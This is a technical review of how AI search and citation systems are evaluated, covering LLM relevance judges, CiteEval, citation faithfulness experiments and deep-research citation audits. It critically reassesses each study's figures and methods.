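The reworded answer to the query "do goldfish grow" said that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size throughout their lives. The usual definition of grade 3 requires the whole passage to be dedicated to the query, so an answer followed by unrelated text deserves a 2. Yu and colleagues instead take the lack of top grades for reworded answers as a failure to recognise meaning. Only the grades of 1 are clearly too low, and the odd wording may explain some of those, since a judge has to know that a goldfish is a cyprinid. The second row is better evidence of a bias towards shared words, at least for Gemma.

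### Changing length and syntax

Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. The model judges gave active and passive versions nearly the same grades. Every judge gave summaries lower grades. Lengthening a passage raised its grade if the original had scored low, but sometimes lowered it if the original had scored high.

Something other than length may explain the effect of the longer versions. The team had chosen passages by the model's first grade, so passages graded 0 could only go up and those graded 3 could only go down. Any rewrite that made the grades a little noisier would produce the same pattern. Noise can't explain why summaries received lower grades overall, but a summary can drop the detail that answers the query. Gemini checked its own rewrites for changes in meaning and may have missed some.

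The models in both studies are far behind today's best, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current judge would behave. GPT-4o and Qwen, the largest of Yu and colleagues' four models, relied less on shared words than several others, which suggests that stronger models have less of this bias.

### Does the bias carry over to support?

There is good reason to suspect that model judges reward shared words when they assess support as well as relevance. Evaluators use the same language models for both tasks, and some entailment models, which judge support directly, also gave credit for shared words. In addition, a sentence in an AI answer tends to share more words with its source than a short query does. However, a judge has less room to be generous with a specific claim than with a query.

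Ordinary test data can't settle the question, because shared words usually indicate support, as they did in Bing Chat's copied answers. A judge that only compared words could therefore score well on it.

A direct test would vary words and support separately. For the claim "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30% in a 2021 trial", the four passages might be:

| | Mostly the claim's words | Mostly other words |
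|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | "In a 2021 trial, the drug cut hospital admissions by 30%." | "In the 2021 study, patients on the medicine had three-tenths fewer inpatient stays." |
| Does not support it | "The 2021 trial tested whether the drug could cut hospital admissions by 30%." | "Patients in the study took one tablet a day or a placebo." |

A judge that assesses meaning accepts the passage that supports the claim in different words and rejects the one that repeats the claim's words without supporting it, while a judge that counts shared words does the opposite.

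Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supporting passages that use the claim's words and 70% of those that use other words. It also accepts 40% of non-supporting passages that use the claim's words and 5% of those that use other words. On a test set split equally between the two easy kinds, supporting passages in the claim's words and non-supporting passages in other words, the judge is right 95% of the time. On an equal mix of the two hard kinds, supporting passages in other words and non-supporting passages in the claim's words, it is right only 65% of the time (the average of 70% and 60%).

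The passages should be the same length, since summaries received lower grades in Yu and colleagues' experiment. People should also label all four without knowing which is which, because a paraphrase may be less clear than the original. If people are also unsure how to label "three-tenths fewer inpatient stays", the model's uncertainty isn't a bias towards shared words.

Yu and colleagues come close to this test by comparing an answer worded differently from the query with a list of the query's words, but they test relevance to the query. Yue and colleagues cover part of the test for support with examples in which one name is swapped, but they don't include the matching case of a supporting passage in different words.

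### Can model labels replace human ones?

Despite these errors, model labels often rank search systems much as human labels do. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 relabel documents from a 2004 TREC track. Kendall's tau between the rankings of 110 runs by human and model labels was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the score. Agreement on 3,000 individual documents varied more, with kappa ranging from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Rewordings of the best prompt gave kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. For comparison, two groups of trained assessors had a kappa of 0.52 on similar documents. Having the model score topicality and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall label helped most, raising kappa by an average of 0.21.

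Thomas and colleagues' best evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where they compared labels with the preferences of the people who had run the searches. GPT-4's labels matched these preferences more often than labels from crowd workers or Microsoft staff did. Bing has used model labels for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers.

Upadhyay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 2024 RAG track, in which UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, judged passages for 77 search runs. The ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's labels had a tau of 0.89 with the fully manual ranking, and they wrote that the labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring runs. When the runs were ranked on each question separately, tau averaged only 0.55.

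Two of their examples complicate the idea that people read for meaning while models match words. One question was about a change Marius made in the Roman Empire. UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage that described him through clues without naming him, but the assessor rejected it. Another question was why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast". UMBRELA rejected a passage about cancer in people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, but the assessor gave it the top grade.

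Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) opposes model judges partly on principle. It argues that search and evaluation are the same problem, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were a good enough judge, developers would use it as the search system. A search system better than the judge would lose marks wherever the two disagreed, so the judge's errors limit how much progress the evaluation can detect.

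Clarke and Dietz tested this worry on the RAG track's data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). Tau fell from 0.89 over all the runs to 0.51 among the best 20, where researchers most need to tell systems apart. Some of this fall is expected, because good systems have similar scores and people had judged only 27 questions. Without a second set of human labels, we can't know how much worse UMBRELA did than another person would have.

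Clarke and Dietz also have stronger evidence. One team had deliberately built a run by having GPT-4o judge and reorder the results of 15 earlier runs. It ranked fifth when UMBRELA judged the runs and 28th when people did. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results with UMBRELA's labels. The results did improve according to people's labels. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's. Among the top five systems, the two sets of labels put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. The simulation is the extreme case, since the same labels both ordered the results and scored them.

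Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for a milder form of circularity, in which the ranker and the judge are different language models. They built an "oracle" ranking by sorting search results by their human labels. Judged by the human labels on the 2019 questions, the oracle had an nDCG of 0.89 and the best ranker based on a language model had 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle scored 0.86 and that ranker scored 0.95.

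The reversal is striking, but the comparison is also circular, because the human labels used to build the oracle were also used to score it. A second group of assessors would probably have given it a lower score too, and we don't know whether they would still have ranked it first.

Balog and colleagues found no similar bias towards text written by a model. If anything, Gemini 1.5 Pro graded passages slightly lower after Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten them. In this test, a shared view of relevance mattered more than a shared prose style.

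The same loop can form with citations if an assistant uses a model judge to remove its own bad citations and an evaluator then uses the same judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good citations and 30% of bad ones, and 60 of an assistant's 100 citations support their claims. The assistant keeps 54 good citations and 12 bad ones, so the share that support their claims rises from 60% to 82%. If the judge gives the same verdicts the second time, the evaluator measures 100%. The filter is useful, but the evaluator needs a different judge, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

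### Fuller instructions and trained classifiers

Some overrating may occur because the judge has too little information. TREC's older topics described what a searcher wanted and which documents would count as relevant, but many model judges receive only a short query. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write such descriptions and then gave them to four open models acting as judges.

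| Share of passages judged relevant | 2019 questions | 2020 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models, query only | 71% | 63% |
| Models, full statement | 60% | 51% |
| People | 44% | 32% |

The model judges also agreed more with one another, and their labels were slightly fairer to systems left out of the pool. These shares appear to count grade 1 as relevant, so they mostly reflect how readily a judge calls a passage related. The line between a related passage and one with an answer matters more for citations, and the results there are less encouraging. Given only the query, the judge GPT-OSS 120B put 29% of the 2019 passages at grade 2 or above, close to the 27% implied for people. With one of the better kinds of full statement, its share fell to 18%, which was too strict.

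Its agreement with people still rose, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.46, but only when the model that wrote the statement had seen one relevant and one irrelevant passage as examples. A statement written from the query alone lowered kappa to 0.37. Part of the gain therefore came from human labels. For the older TREC topics, GPT-OSS 120B reached a kappa of 0.56 with statements written by people and 0.44 with the best machine-written ones.

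The classifiers that Gienapp and colleagues trained for each topic depend much more explicitly on human labels. On the 2020 questions, their agreement with the assessors (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 to 0.88 when they were trained on 64 to 256 labelled passages per topic. Five prompted models, including GPT-4o, reached only 0.32 to 0.58, and adding eight labelled examples to the prompt didn't consistently improve agreement. The comparison may overstate the classifiers' advantage, because the team measured agreement on the complete set of labels, which seems to include the passages used for training.

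A classifier for one topic is not useful as a general search system, so circularity is less likely, but a developer could still cheat by using the classifier to reorder results for that topic. The classifier could also learn the topic's vocabulary instead of what counts as an answer, so it should be given the same tests with inserted words.

Fuller instructions are the easier remedy to adapt for checking whether a source supports a claim, since the judge could receive each claim already split into single facts. A separate classifier for each claim is much less practical, because it would need dozens of labelled passages for a sentence that may have only one or two citations, which a person could read in a few minutes.

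## CiteEval and citation faithfulness: whether support alone makes a good citation

Even a judge that never mistook shared words for support would be answering too narrow a question, as Xu, Qi and colleagues argue in *CiteEval* (2025). Entailment tests such as AIS and ALCE compare a sentence only with the passages it cites. CiteEval, a framework for rating citations, rests on three other principles:

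- Judge the cited passages against everything the search returned, because a better source may have been available.
- Allow for sentences whose content doesn't come from the search results.
- Use finer grades than two or three levels of support, and take account of redundant citations and the credibility of sources.

For a sentence *R<sub>i</sub>* with cited passages *C<sub>i</sub>*, the two approaches are

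$$\text{entailment: } r_i = \text{NLI}(\text{concat}(C_i),\, R_i) \qquad\qquad \text{CiteEval: } r_i = f(C_i;\ S, R, Q)$$

where NLI is an entailment model, *S* is the full set of retrieved passages, *R* is the whole answer and *Q* is the question.

### What the annotators did

Annotators read the question, the answer and all the retrieved passages (up to ten), then took each sentence through three steps:

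1. Decide where its content comes from: the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences from the retrieved passages go on to the next steps.
2. Edit the citations to make them as good as possible with few changes.
3. Rate the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent).

The second step has six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Reason | Share |
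|---|---|---|
| Delete: misleading | The source is irrelevant | 6.9% |
| Delete: substandard | Another source is more helpful | 1.3% |
| Delete: redundant | Other citations are enough | 4.5% |
| Add: evidence | Something in the sentence lacks support | 11.3% |
| Add: refinement | This source should replace a weaker one | 1.4% |
| Add: credibility | Support is complete, but this source strengthens it | 6.7% |
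| Keep | No change needed | 67.8% |

The resulting benchmark, CiteBench, has human ratings for 1,200 answers that four models gave to 300 questions from three datasets. Three people annotated each answer independently. They agreed more on where sentences came from (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.980) than on the ratings (0.774). About 62% of the ratings were 5 and 10% were 1.

### A better source passed over, and a sentence that needs no source

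In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the significance of Newton's First Law. The answer says the law "establishes the concept of inertia" and cites a science-fiction film script, although the search also found a physics book. The script supports the sentence, so ALCE would give the citation full marks for recall and precision. A CiteEval annotator would delete the script as substandard and add the book as a refinement. The rating would probably be 4, though the guidelines don't cover this case explicitly.

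The objection to the script concerns its reliability, not its support. A rating of 4 can also mean that a sentence is only "mostly supported", so the annotators' edits are needed to tell which problem a citation has. The edits also suggest that the script's problem is rare, since annotators marked only 1.3% of citations as substandard. Annotators much more often added missing evidence or removed an irrelevant source, and an ordinary support check should catch both faults. They also can't notice a better source that the search missed, and a pool has the same limit.

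Another answer includes the calculation "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories." The figure follows from earlier sentences, so there is no passage to cite. If the answer has three other sentences with perfect citations, ALCE gives it a recall of 3/4, because an uncited sentence scores 0. CiteEval excludes the calculation and averages the scores of the other three sentences, so the answer gets a perfect score. That seems right, as long as someone checks the arithmetic separately.

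Leaving out sentences that come from the model's own knowledge is riskier. In Xu and colleagues' example, an answer gives the formula of phenol when the passages mention only its molar mass. But the guidelines put "unsupported facts" in the same category, and annotators don't rate the citations on these sentences. Suppose the search finds nothing about deaths, but an answer claims that the heart drug cut deaths by 12% and cites the passage on how the trial was set up. ALCE would score this sentence 0. CiteEval's guidelines would leave it out of the average, so its bad citation wouldn't count.

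A sentence that mixes supported and unsupported claims can't get a 5, so a system could raise its average by putting each unsupported claim in a separate sentence. The effect is small in CiteBench because only 3.1% of the sentences came from the model's own knowledge. It would be larger with a poor search component, and it hides citations to topically adjacent sources, which are the most important to find in an evaluation.

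### How well the automatic metric matches people

The automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o carry out the same three steps. It combines GPT-4o's own rating with a second one predicted from the edits:

$$r_i = b + \sum_{k} d(a_k)\,\frac{|A_{i,k}|}{|A_i|}$$

Here |*A<sub>i,k</sub>*|/|*A<sub>i</sub>*| is the share of sentence *i*'s edits that are of type *a<sub>k</sub>*. The weights *d* and the constant *b* come from a regression on human ratings of 200 answers. In that regression, a missing citation lowered the rating more than an unnecessary one.

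The table shows each metric's correlation (Pearson's) with the human ratings of single sentences in the other 1,000 answers.

| Metric | Judge | All sentences that need a citation | Cited sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | T5-XXL | 0.409 | 0.227 |
| Yue and colleagues' classes | GPT-4-turbo | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.329 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.469 |

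CiteEval-Auto ranks first, but part of its lead comes from using a stronger judge. LQAC tests support, as AutoAIS does, but uses GPT-4o, as CiteEval-Auto does, and it closes about 60% of the gap between the two in the first column. The remaining gap of 0.12 is a fairer estimate of what the new criteria add.

In the second column, the metric based on Yue and colleagues' classes almost matches CiteEval-Auto. That metric's two figures are identical, perhaps because it was scored only on cited sentences. It does much worse than CiteEval-Auto on whole answers, at 0.196 against 0.502. CiteEval-Auto's drop from 0.731 to 0.469 suggests that much of its agreement with people came from sentences with no citation, which are easy to mark down.

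The comparison also favours CiteEval-Auto because the human ratings follow CiteEval's guidelines and GPT-4o receives the same guidelines in its prompt. The correlations therefore show that the metric applies CiteEval's definition of a good citation well, but not that the definition serves readers better. Xu and colleagues leave the effect on readers' trust and checking to future studies.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

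Both the entailment tests and CiteEval evaluate the finished answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, object that a citation also implies something about where the answer came from. They call a citation *correct* if the document supports the claim, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal influence on the claim. Suppose a model states from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that supports it. The citation is correct but not faithful, which they call *post-rationalisation*. The answer looks exactly the same as one the model took from the page.

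They tested for it with Command R+, a model trained to give grounded answers:

1. Command R+ answered questions from five retrieved documents, marking the words that each citation covered.
2. The team took one of these phrases, such as "Carl Weathers", and added it to the end of another document.
3. Command R+ answered again, and the team checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase. They dropped the 30 to 37% of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear.

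| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| One retrieved for an unrelated question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| One the model had called relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) |

When answering who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ once cited a copy of Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address with "Carl Weathers" added at the end.

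This is good evidence that a few matching words can attract a citation, but much weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, Command R+ still cited its two original documents and may well have used them. Wallat and colleagues' summary that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" overstates the result, because 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation under one condition.

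Some altered documents may also have contained real evidence. When Command R+ received only the altered document, it produced the phrase again in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 43% when it received documents it had originally cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control measuring how often the model cited the same document without the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, this rate was zero. Planting four words raised it to 9–15% on three Wikipedia-based question sets and to 3% on one based on web pages. Their prompt allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original, which may partly explain why the rates were so far below 57%. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

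In one of their cases, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The summary already mentioned the Joker, so the added words bring it close to stating the claim. Khan and Bhuyan admit that citing such a passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

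Another approach is to look inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, each with either a supporting document or a distractor, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to find which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question, and the activations at the answer were not among the most decisive.

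Their distractors make this hard to interpret, though. For a question about Uganda's capital, a distractor would be a similar sentence about something else, so the model could tell the two documents apart just by matching names. A document saying that Uganda borders Kenya would have been a better test of whether the model also checks for support.

### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested reliance more directly by changing a fact in the retrieved passages. In one example, they changed the year the Seljuk Empire began from 1037 to 1866. A model relying on the passages would answer 1866, but the model answered 1037 from memory and still cited two of the passages. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of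 the claims from memory still had a citation.

The rate depends on the size of the change. With Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when dates were shifted by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were shifted by 120 to 200 years. A model should reject an absurd date, so the smaller change gives a better estimate of ordinary reliance on memory.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models were no better than chance at identifying claims that a model had made from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This argument is sound for ordinary passages, because if the source and the model's memory agree, checking whether the source supports the claim can't show which one the model used.

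But it doesn't explain their result. In their test of Qwen2.5 7B, the model made 35 claims from memory, and the edited passages no longer contained the value given in any of them. An accurate check of support should therefore have rejected all 35 citations. The result mostly shows that the entailment model missed swapped dates, much as the models in Yue and colleagues' tests missed swapped names.

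### Kinds of support

In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) accept support as the standard but find "supported or unsupported" too coarse. They propose telling readers how a source supports a sentence. The table applies their categories to an invented source that reads, "Hospital admissions fell by 30% in patients taking the drug."

| Relation | Sentence in the answer | Likely result under AIS |
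|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "Hospital admissions fell by 30%" | Pass |
| Paraphrase | Patients on the drug had 30% fewer admissions | Pass |
| Deduction | Admissions fell by more than a quarter | Pass |
| Support that depends on an assumption | The drug freed up hospital beds (if stays didn't get longer) | Doubtful |
| Induction | The drug will keep future patients out of hospital | Fail |

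The first three sentences all pass, but a reader can check the quotation at a glance, while checking the deduction takes some thought. Even a paraphrase can subtly change what the source says. When Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems about a company's revenue, one gave the source's figure for "total revenue" as "revenue", which may not be what the user meant.

This proposal has no annotated data so far, and some of its boundaries look hard to apply. Sarkar and colleagues class "the cat is able to sit" as a deduction from "The cat sat on the mat", but class "an animal sat on the mat" as dependent on the assumption that a cat is an animal. An annotator could reasonably swap these labels, since the first inference assumes that whatever has sat is able to sit. Sarkar and colleagues concede that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise, and that annotators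 may not apply fine categories consistently.

### Which standard suits which purpose

A defender of the entailment test can reply that someone checking a claim only needs to know whether the cited page supports it, regardless of which passages the system left uncited or how the model reached its answer. This argument is convincing for a reader or an outside auditor, who usually can't see the uncited passages.

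There is mixed evidence for the further argument that richer criteria cause more disagreement. CiteEval's annotators agreed on ratings about as well as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators did on attribution, though this took three pilot rounds and a dedicated team to check the annotations. People agreed less about reliance. When three annotators judged whether answers in Abbas and colleagues' experiment came from memory or the passages, pairwise kappa was only 0.49 to 0.60. They tended to attribute an answer to memory when the model had repeated a planted error and objected to it. Reliance should therefore be tested by experiment rather than by asking assessors.

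CiteEval is most useful to a developer who can see all the retrieved passages and wants to know why a system chooses poor ones. The edits are more informative than the rating for this purpose, but the developer should still count unsupported sentences separately. Sarkar and colleagues' categories would suit interface design, where readers could use a label such as "deduction" to decide which sentences to check first.

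Faithfulness matters to anyone who needs answers to change when the sources do. Suppose a hospital's assistant says that a drug cut admissions by 30% and cites an internal page with the same figure. The citation passes every test of support. If the hospital then corrects the page to 13%, an assistant that relied on the page will change its answer, while one that relied on memory may keep saying 30% and citing the corrected page. But a model that relies on its sources also repeats their mistakes. After Abbas and colleagues changed the date in the passages, Qwen2.5 7B answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967 and gave two citations.

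## Deep-research reports: scoring topical match and factual support separately

A deep-research agent searches the web many times and then writes a long report, often with dozens of citations. Few readers will open that many links, so evaluators usually have a model judge check them. In the dominant benchmark for these agents, the judge answers one question about each citation. Researchers at the accounting firm PwC used three questions, and the results differed widely.

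### DeepResearch Bench: one question per citation

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks collected from experts in 22 fields, with half the tasks in English and half in Chinese. For the benchmark's citation scores, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the statements in a report along with the web addresses they cite. If several statements give the same fact and cite the same page, only one stays on the list. A program then fetches each page, and Gemini checks whether the page has enough evidence for the statement.

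In the notation of *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), let *N<sub>u,t</sub>* be the number of unique statement-page pairs in the report for task *t*, and *N<sub>s,t</sub>* the number that Gemini finds supported. Over a set of tasks *T*, the two scores are

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}} \qquad\qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} N_{s,t}$$

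| System (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

The count of effective citations has no penalty for bad ones. Gemini's reports had by far the most supported pairs, but they also had roughly 25 unsupported pairs each, compared with three or four in each of Perplexity's.

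*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) adds that redundant sources inflate this count. It also objects that the judge sees each citation alone, so a claim that combines two sources can fail once for each. The paper raises this partly to explain its own system's accuracy score, but the objection is sound. The benchmark's second edition replaced these citation scores with a measure of whether the report contains the relevant facts. The new measure avoids the double penalty but presumably no longer tests whether the links are attached to the right sentences.

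### Three questions per citation

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe the PwC team's method:

1. An agent with web search writes a report in Markdown, a plain-text format in which links have a recognisable form.
2. A parser splits the report into sentences and finds the links for each one. No language model takes part in this step. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also assigns it to the uncited sentences before it.
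3. A program fetches each cited page.
4. Every pairing of a sentence with a page gets three scores, each either 0 or 1.

| Score | 1 if | 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Link Works | The page opens and has content | There is an error, a timeout or a block |
| Relevant Content | A model judge finds that the page addresses the same topic as the claim | It doesn't |
| Fact Check | A model judge finds the facts "supported or consistent" | They are "contradicted, absent, or uncertain" |

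The team ran 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. The table lists the models from highest to lowest score on facts. Its last column shows the share of questions for which a model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Facts | On topic | Gap in points | Link works | Cited reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 95.7% | 18.9 | 98.7% | 90.0% |
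| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 91.1% | 22.2 | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 92.3% | 33.5 | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 89.8% | 31.1 | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Codex | 54.1% | 91.9% | 37.8 | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 88.3% | 36.5 | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 51.4% | 64.9% | 13.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% |
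| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 80.7% | 32.2 | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 93.7% | 46.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 82.9% | 37.7 | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 87.4% | 48.5 | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 34.3% | 60.6% | 26.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 24.4% | 68.7% | 44.3 | 83.9% | 40.0% |

All 11 frontier models scored above 80% on topical match, but their scores on factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 came second on topical match and tenth on factual support. At least 46% of its citations led to an on-topic page that got no credit for factual support, even if every page that supported its claims was also on topic. For Claude Opus 4.5, the minimum was 19%. Ranking the models by topical match alone would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 21 points higher on factual support.

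Search by similarity would produce a gap in this direction. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of looking for evidence that treatment X reduces symptom Y. The search returns papers that mention both, whether they report a benefit, report none or address a different question.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in the table, but some audits of newer systems don't check whether sources support the claims they are cited for. *BizSage* (2026), which presents an agent for business research, checks whether cited works exist, have correct details and are on topic. It found no invented works among the agent's 894 citations, while about 40% of a rival's valid citations came from unrelated fields. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) concerns whether references are real and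 can be checked. An agent could do well on both audits and still cite the passage on the heart-drug trial's design as support for the trial's result.

### What a zero on facts can mean

A score of 0 on Fact Check covers several failures. The passage reporting a 13% fall would get 0 for the claim of a 30% fall, and so would the design passage. A page the program couldn't open probably gets 0 too. *CompareDR* (2026), a more recent benchmark for research reports, has separate labels for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and instructs its judge not to count a failed download as a contradiction. It labels the truth of the claim separately, using evidence from other sources. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests financial agents, also separates claims that aren't grounded in the agent's records from claims that outside evidence refutes.

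Several of Onweller and colleagues' choices could lower the score for facts without much effect on the score for topic, which would widen the gap between them:

- The topic judge reads only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words. That is usually enough to identify a subject. The paper doesn't mention a limit for the fact judge, but its pseudocode gives both judges the same page text. If the limit applies to both, a fact further down the page counts as absent. For example, if 80% of citations were good but a quarter of the supporting facts came after the cut, the judge would find support for only 60%.
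- The parser applies citations backwards. Suppose a paragraph says that the heart drug reached the market in 2019, that doctors mostly prescribe it to older patients, and that it cut admissions by 30% in a 2021 trial. If a link to the trial's results follows the last sentence, the parser creates three pairs. All three should pass on topic, but two will probably fail on facts, even if the agent meant the link only for the last sentence.
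- The judge considers each page alone, as in DeepResearch Bench, so it can reject both halves of a claim's evidence.

The backward rule lowers the score of a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph more than the score of a model that cites every sentence. Because this error depends on the system, it can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

However, the definition also lets the fact judge accept facts that are "consistent" with the page, and the design passage is consistent with a 30% fall. A lenient judge could therefore give the claim a 1, while a stricter one would find that the page doesn't report the result.

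A comparison with human labels would help show how much these choices matter, but the paper reports little of this kind. The team calibrated the fact judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts and gives no rate of agreement. Even 100 verdicts, or about seven per model if spread evenly, are too few to estimate the judge's error rates for 14 models. Reviewing verdicts is still a reasonable method. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts' accuracy on claims from research reports rose to 90.9% after three further rounds of revising the labels, and *DeepFact* concludes that experts are better at auditing labels than at assigning them in one attempt.

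The number of questions also seems smaller than the 130 given in the paper. Success rates such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7% match 25, 28 and 29 out of 30, but 130 questions can't produce them. For example, 108 successes out of 130 would be 83.1%, and 109 would be 83.8%. Each model therefore probably answered about 30 questions, in which case Pixtral Large's row comes from five reports.

Other audits suggest how much the method affects the result. Du and colleagues found citation accuracies of 78% to 94% for the 2025 systems listed above, on tasks that Onweller and colleagues partly reused. Newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at citing. The systems differed, since Du and colleagues tested several finished commercial products while the PwC team ran models inside its own agent. But Du and colleagues also used a language model to match statements to links, which avoids a fixed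 backward rule. A third audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), gives its judge the full text of each document and allows a grade for partial support. Rasheed and colleagues report that it found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, close to the PwC range. A large shortfall in support is therefore credible, but the exact rates in the PwC table are not a good guide to how often a reader would find a claim unsupported.

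### More searching and fewer supported facts

The PwC team also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, an agent could make before writing its report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: on topic | GPT-5.4: facts | Claude Opus 4.6: on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
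| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score on facts fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, while both stayed above 92% on topic. An evaluator who measured only topical match would have noticed almost nothing. (The paper describes the average fall as "approximately 42%", but this is in percentage points. As a share of the starting score, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude 28%.)

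The general direction is believable because both models declined, but the individual rows look unreliable. Claude's percentages at 10, 50 and 70 calls are exactly what totals of 39, 49 and 47 citations would produce. GPT-5.4's scores on facts fit 11 of 14 citations at 2 calls and 20 of 120 at 150. Larger totals would also fit, but if these are right, some rows may come from only one or two reports, since the team checked 2,159 links for GPT-5.4 in the main comparison, or about 70 per report if there were 30 reports. A single difficult question could then explain why GPT-5.4's score more than halved between 100 and 150 calls.

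The rows also fit poorly with the main comparison, where the frontier models apparently made between 73 and 211 calls. GPT-5.4 still scored 47.7% on facts there, higher than in any row of this test with 10 or more calls.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That may well be right, but an agent that searches more could also write more specific sentences. "The drug reduces admissions" is easier to support than "the drug cut admissions by 30% among patients over 75 in a 2021 trial", so the score could fall even if the agent mixed up its sources no more often. Longer paragraphs with fewer links would also lower the score, because of the backward rule. An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking agents to write about the same list of facts after 2 calls and after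 150, with a citation for each fact.

### Why FullCite scored higher on support than on relevance

Yeginbergen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested their system, FullCite, with support scoring slightly higher than relevance. The wording of the judge's instructions may explain this. The paper describes the relevance score as measuring relevance to the claim, but its scoring guide is worded in terms of the question, with the lowest grade for a passage that "has nothing to do with the question". A passage that fully supports a claim may be of little use for the question.

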